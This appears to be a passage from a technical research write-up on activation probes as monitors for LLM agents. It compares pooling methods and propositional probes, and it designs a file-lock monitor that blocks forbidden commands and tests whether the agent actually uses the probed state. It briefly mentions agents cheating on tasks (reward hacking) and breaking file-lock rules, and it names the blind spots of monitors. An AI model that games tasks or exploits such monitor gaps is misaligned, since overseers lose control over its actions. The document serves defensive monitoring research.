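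No single way of reading tokens is clearly best for short texts either. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026), probes classified single sentences from company reports and news articles by whether they were about environmental, social or governance matters. The most accurate probe read the last token for environmental sentences (95.1%) and used max pooling for social (92.2%) and governance ones (86.4%). The margins of error are 1 to 1.6 points, so small differences between these methods could be due to chance.

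Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, found a more consistent order when they tested probes for toxic prompts on three models. Fixed pooling did worst, learned attention weights did better, and a larger probe with several attention heads did best. On Llama-3.2-3B, their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 73.5, 80.5 and 84.5. However, the probes have about 3,000, 100,000 and 35 million trainable parameters, and they combine layers as well as tokens. The gain may come from the extra capacity rather than from choosing better positions.

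"Max pooling" can also mean two things. The maximum in the table above always comes from one token. Meyoyan and Del Corro instead take the largest value of each coordinate across tokens and feed the resulting vector to a classifier. That vector can combine coordinates from many tokens and may not match any single token's vector.

### Past events and current states

Most of these probes detect events in a text. If a user has asked for help with an attack, that stays true whatever comes later, so it makes sense to keep the highest score. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) also describes event detection, using probes for signs that an agent is cheating on its task.

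A lock is different because a later event can make an earlier reading false. Suppose a probe reads 5 where the text states that gamma.log is locked, −5 where it states that the file is unlocked, and 0 elsewhere, including at a notice that the lock has been toggled.

| What the text says, in order | Maximum | Mean | Latest reading other than 0 | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked, then unlocked | 5 | 0 | −5 | Unlocked |
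| Unlocked, then locked | 5 | 0 | 5 | Locked |
| Locked, then toggled | 5 | Above 0 | 5 | Unlocked |

The maximum gives the same answer in all three cases, so it returns an outdated value in two of them. Softmax, attention and MultiMax, like the mean and the maximum, ignore the order of the vectors. They can distinguish the first two histories only if the vectors themselves reflect the order, for instance if the vector at the second statement records that it replaces an earlier one.

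Taking the latest reading handles the first two cases but fails after a toggle, because the notice doesn't contain the new value. A monitor can get the new value only if the model has combined the notice with the earlier statement, or if the monitor combines them itself.

Pooling across token positions can make it harder to tell whether the model worked out a state or the probe did. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the written reasoning of forecasting models and argue that pooling recovers information that no single position retains. That is useful for predicting whether a forecast is correct. In a lock monitor, however, a flexible pooled probe might combine "locked" and "toggled" even though the agent never did, and the monitor would then report a correct state that the agent itself doesn't represent.

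### Joining values from different tokens

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, recover a list of facts instead of a single score. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The method has two steps:

1. **Read the values.** For each category, such as countries, a probe examines every token and returns a value or "none".
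2. **Join them.** For each country, occupation or food, the method compares the vector at that token with the vectors at the names and attaches the value to the closest name.

In the first step, each possible value $i$ has a direction $u_i$, which is the average vector for that value minus the average over all values. The probe returns the value with the largest product $u_i \cdot x$, or "none" if no product exceeds a threshold. The second step uses the similarity

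$$d(x_s, x_t) = x_s^\top U S^2 U^\top x_t$$

where $U$ contains 50 directions that carry binding information, out of the 5,120 dimensions of Tulu-2-13B, and $S$ sets their weights. To check these directions, the researchers swapped the parts of two names' vectors that lie along them. The model's answers about the two people switched as expected. The swap also worked with a third person, even though the researchers had derived the directions from texts about two.

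The table gives the share of texts for which each method recovered all six facts. "Asking the model" means asking it a separate question about each fact.

| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple template | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Short story | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Story in Spanish | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Template, after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Short story, after the same instruction | 0.04 | 0.55 |
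| Story in Spanish, model fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.09 |

All the facts were recovered correctly for only 0.55 of the short stories, but the average overlap between the recovered and true facts was 0.90, which implies about 0.78 for the stories with an error. One missing fact would give 0.83 and one wrong fact 0.71, so a typical failure involves only one or two of the six facts.

The instruction to answer the opposite ruined the model's answers but hardly affected the probes. This is good evidence that activations can be more reliable than answers when the prompt interferes with the answers. The facts are easy to find, though, because the text states each of them. Joining them is harder, and when Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 binding directions with random ones, the method recovered no complete set of facts.

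The method has limits that matter for agents. With three people, the similarity scores didn't clearly separate the second from the third. Each category is a closed list of 14 to 60 values. The category also determines the relation, so the method treats any country as the place where someone lives.

The texts also describe no state changes. After "Greg lives in Peru" and "Greg moves to Italy", the procedure would probably attach both countries to Greg, because it generates a fact for every value it detects. Feng and colleagues leave state changes to future work.

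### A monitor for file locks

The file system that Mouseli and Moayedi built, where a background job toggles locks without stating the new values, is a good setting for designing a monitor that does handle changes. The simplest monitor doesn't need activations. If $L_0$ is a file's last stated value (1 for locked, 0 for unlocked) and $k$ is the number of toggles since then, its current value is

$$L = (L_0 + k) \bmod 2$$

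A program can replay the event log, calculate $L$ and block any command that would move or delete a locked file. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a related system that keeps a list of facts outside the model and inserts it into the prompt. The system marks values that depend on something that has since changed and instructs the model to recompute them. For locks, the program can do this calculation itself.

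A probe adds little if the only goal is to stop forbidden commands. It also can't detect a change that leaves no trace in the transcript, such as another user silently unlocking gamma.log. But a probe could help if the program can't parse the evidence, such as a colleague's message saying they have "finished with the gamma log".

Its other use is to explain why an agent tries to move or delete a file.

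| Lock according to the log | Lock according to the probe | What the attempt suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Unlocked | The agent may have the wrong picture |
| Locked | Locked | The agent may know the state but fail to apply the rule |
| Unlocked | Locked | The command is allowed, but the agent may be ignoring the rule |
| Unlocked | Unlocked | Nothing unusual |

The second row matters because most of Qwen3-8B's violations without reasoning involved files whose lock it could report correctly. In this design, the log alone determines whether a command runs, and the probe only helps decide which attempts a person should review.

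That division of labour suits current activation monitors. Anthropic already runs them in production, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey says Anthropic wants them because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning may reveal less.

### Three places to read a lock

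The monitor could read the file's lock state at the file's name, at the command position or after an extra question. The resource estimates below assume four files and a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 numbers per vector. They leave out the agent's own computation.

| Where the monitor reads | What it can miss | Approximate cost per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Latest mention of each file's name | Anything that happened after the mention | 33,000 operations |
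| Last token before the command | Locks that the model hasn't gathered there | 33,000 operations |
| After a question about each file | The value that affects the command, if it differs from the answer | 1 trillion operations |

**File names.** Word order matters here too, since the vector at the name could hold the new value in "A background job toggled the lock on gamma.log" but not in "gamma.log: lock toggled". The monitor could also wait until the agent has written a command such as `mv gamma.log archive/` and read the vector at the name there before the command runs. That vector can draw on the whole history and belongs to the file in question. But the agent has already chosen the file by then, so the vector may no longer contain the reason for the choice.

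The command position, the last token before the command, can also draw on all the earlier text, but it doesn't name a file. Tang and colleagues found that a single vector at the end of a box story didn't consistently encode the contents of every box, so a probe that reads all four locks from this one token may fail. The vector at this position may encode only the next command.

**An appended question.** The software can copy the conversation, add "Is gamma.log currently locked?" and read the answer without showing the question to the agent. The question specifies which lock the model should look up. Four 15-token questions add 60 tokens if the software reuses the stored computation for the transcript. Without reuse, reprocessing a 5,000-token transcript for each question would add another 20,000 tokens.

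Anthropic uses this method to detect misuse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each of Claude's responses and have the model assess the conversation. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. But judging whether a request is harmful is a different task from tracking a lock. In the file-lock experiments, the model often answered with the outdated value when it didn't reason first, and the answer and the command depended on different tokens. Letting the model reason first can improve the answer, but the monitor then reads a state that the agent may not have computed on its own.

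Taking more readings also raises the chance of a false alarm during an episode. If each reading has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, checking four files on each of eight turns produces at least one false alarm in 28% of episodes. Checking only the file named in the drafted command reduces that to 8%.

### Does the probe follow changes?

To train the probe, the designer should label each mention of a file with the lock's value at that point in the log. Tang and colleagues labelled their boxes this way, so the correct contents of Box 1 grew from one mention to the next. In about half of the training examples, the written value should be outdated, so that the probe can't succeed by ignoring the toggles.

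The test should report accuracy separately for each number of toggles, because this exposes two shortcuts.

| What the probe has learned | No toggle | One toggle | Two toggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the written value | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Reverse the written value if there was any toggle | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Read the current value | Right | Right | Right |

Mouseli and Moayedi's probes on Qwen3.5-9B show why a single overall score isn't enough. On the paired transcripts with opposite opening values, the layer 8 probe ranked 98% of pairs correctly without a toggle but only 15% with one. The layer 24 probe ranked 94% and 65% correctly. Layer 24 may hold some information about the current value, but the 65% result comes from only 65 pairs and was the best of several layers.

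A second set of tests should toggle beta.log in one transcript and gamma.log in the other. The two transcripts use nearly the same words, so a probe that detects only that some lock has changed can't identify which file is affected.

The designer should then compare the probe with the replay program on the same transcripts. With a complete log, the probe can at best match the program at reading locks, so it is more useful to test whether adding the probe's reading to the true lock improves predictions of which commands the agent will attempt. If it doesn't, the probe's reading has no practical value when the log is complete. The comparison should also include transcripts in which some changes appear only in ordinary prose, because the program could miss those changes and the probe might still detect them.

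### Does the command depend on what the probe reads?

A probe can pass all of these tests by reading a value that the agent doesn't use. To check this, the researcher takes two transcripts that differ only in gamma.log's opening value and contain the same toggles, and measures the log-probability that the agent will move the file. The researcher first copies the whole vector at the monitored position from one transcript to the other, then copies only the part that the probe reads. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the second change is

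$$x' = x + \big(\hat{w} \cdot (x_{\text{source}} - x)\big)\,\hat{w}$$

| What changes the command | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The whole vector and the probe's part | The command uses what the probe reads |
| Only the whole vector | The position matters, but the probe reads something else there |
| Neither | The command depends on other positions or on another copy of the value |

As controls, the researcher should make changes of the same size along random directions and copy the vectors at other files' names. The effect should be specific to gamma.log, since a change that makes the agent less likely to move any file may only have damaged the vector. If neither change has an effect, copying the vectors at all mentions of gamma.log at the same time would test for redundant copies. The probe's direction should come from the labelled transcripts rather than from a search for the largest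 effect, which can find pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

The test also needs an agent whose commands follow the lock's current value. Without reasoning, the two models that Mouseli and Moayedi tested almost never acted on the current value after a toggle. With reasoning, the latest written plan largely determined the command, so the researcher should repeat the test after the agent has reasoned. If copying vectors from the event log then has no effect but replacing the reasoning does, the monitor should read the file names in the reasoning instead. The researcher should also compare the probe with a program or language model that reads the reasoning, which may predict the command just as well.
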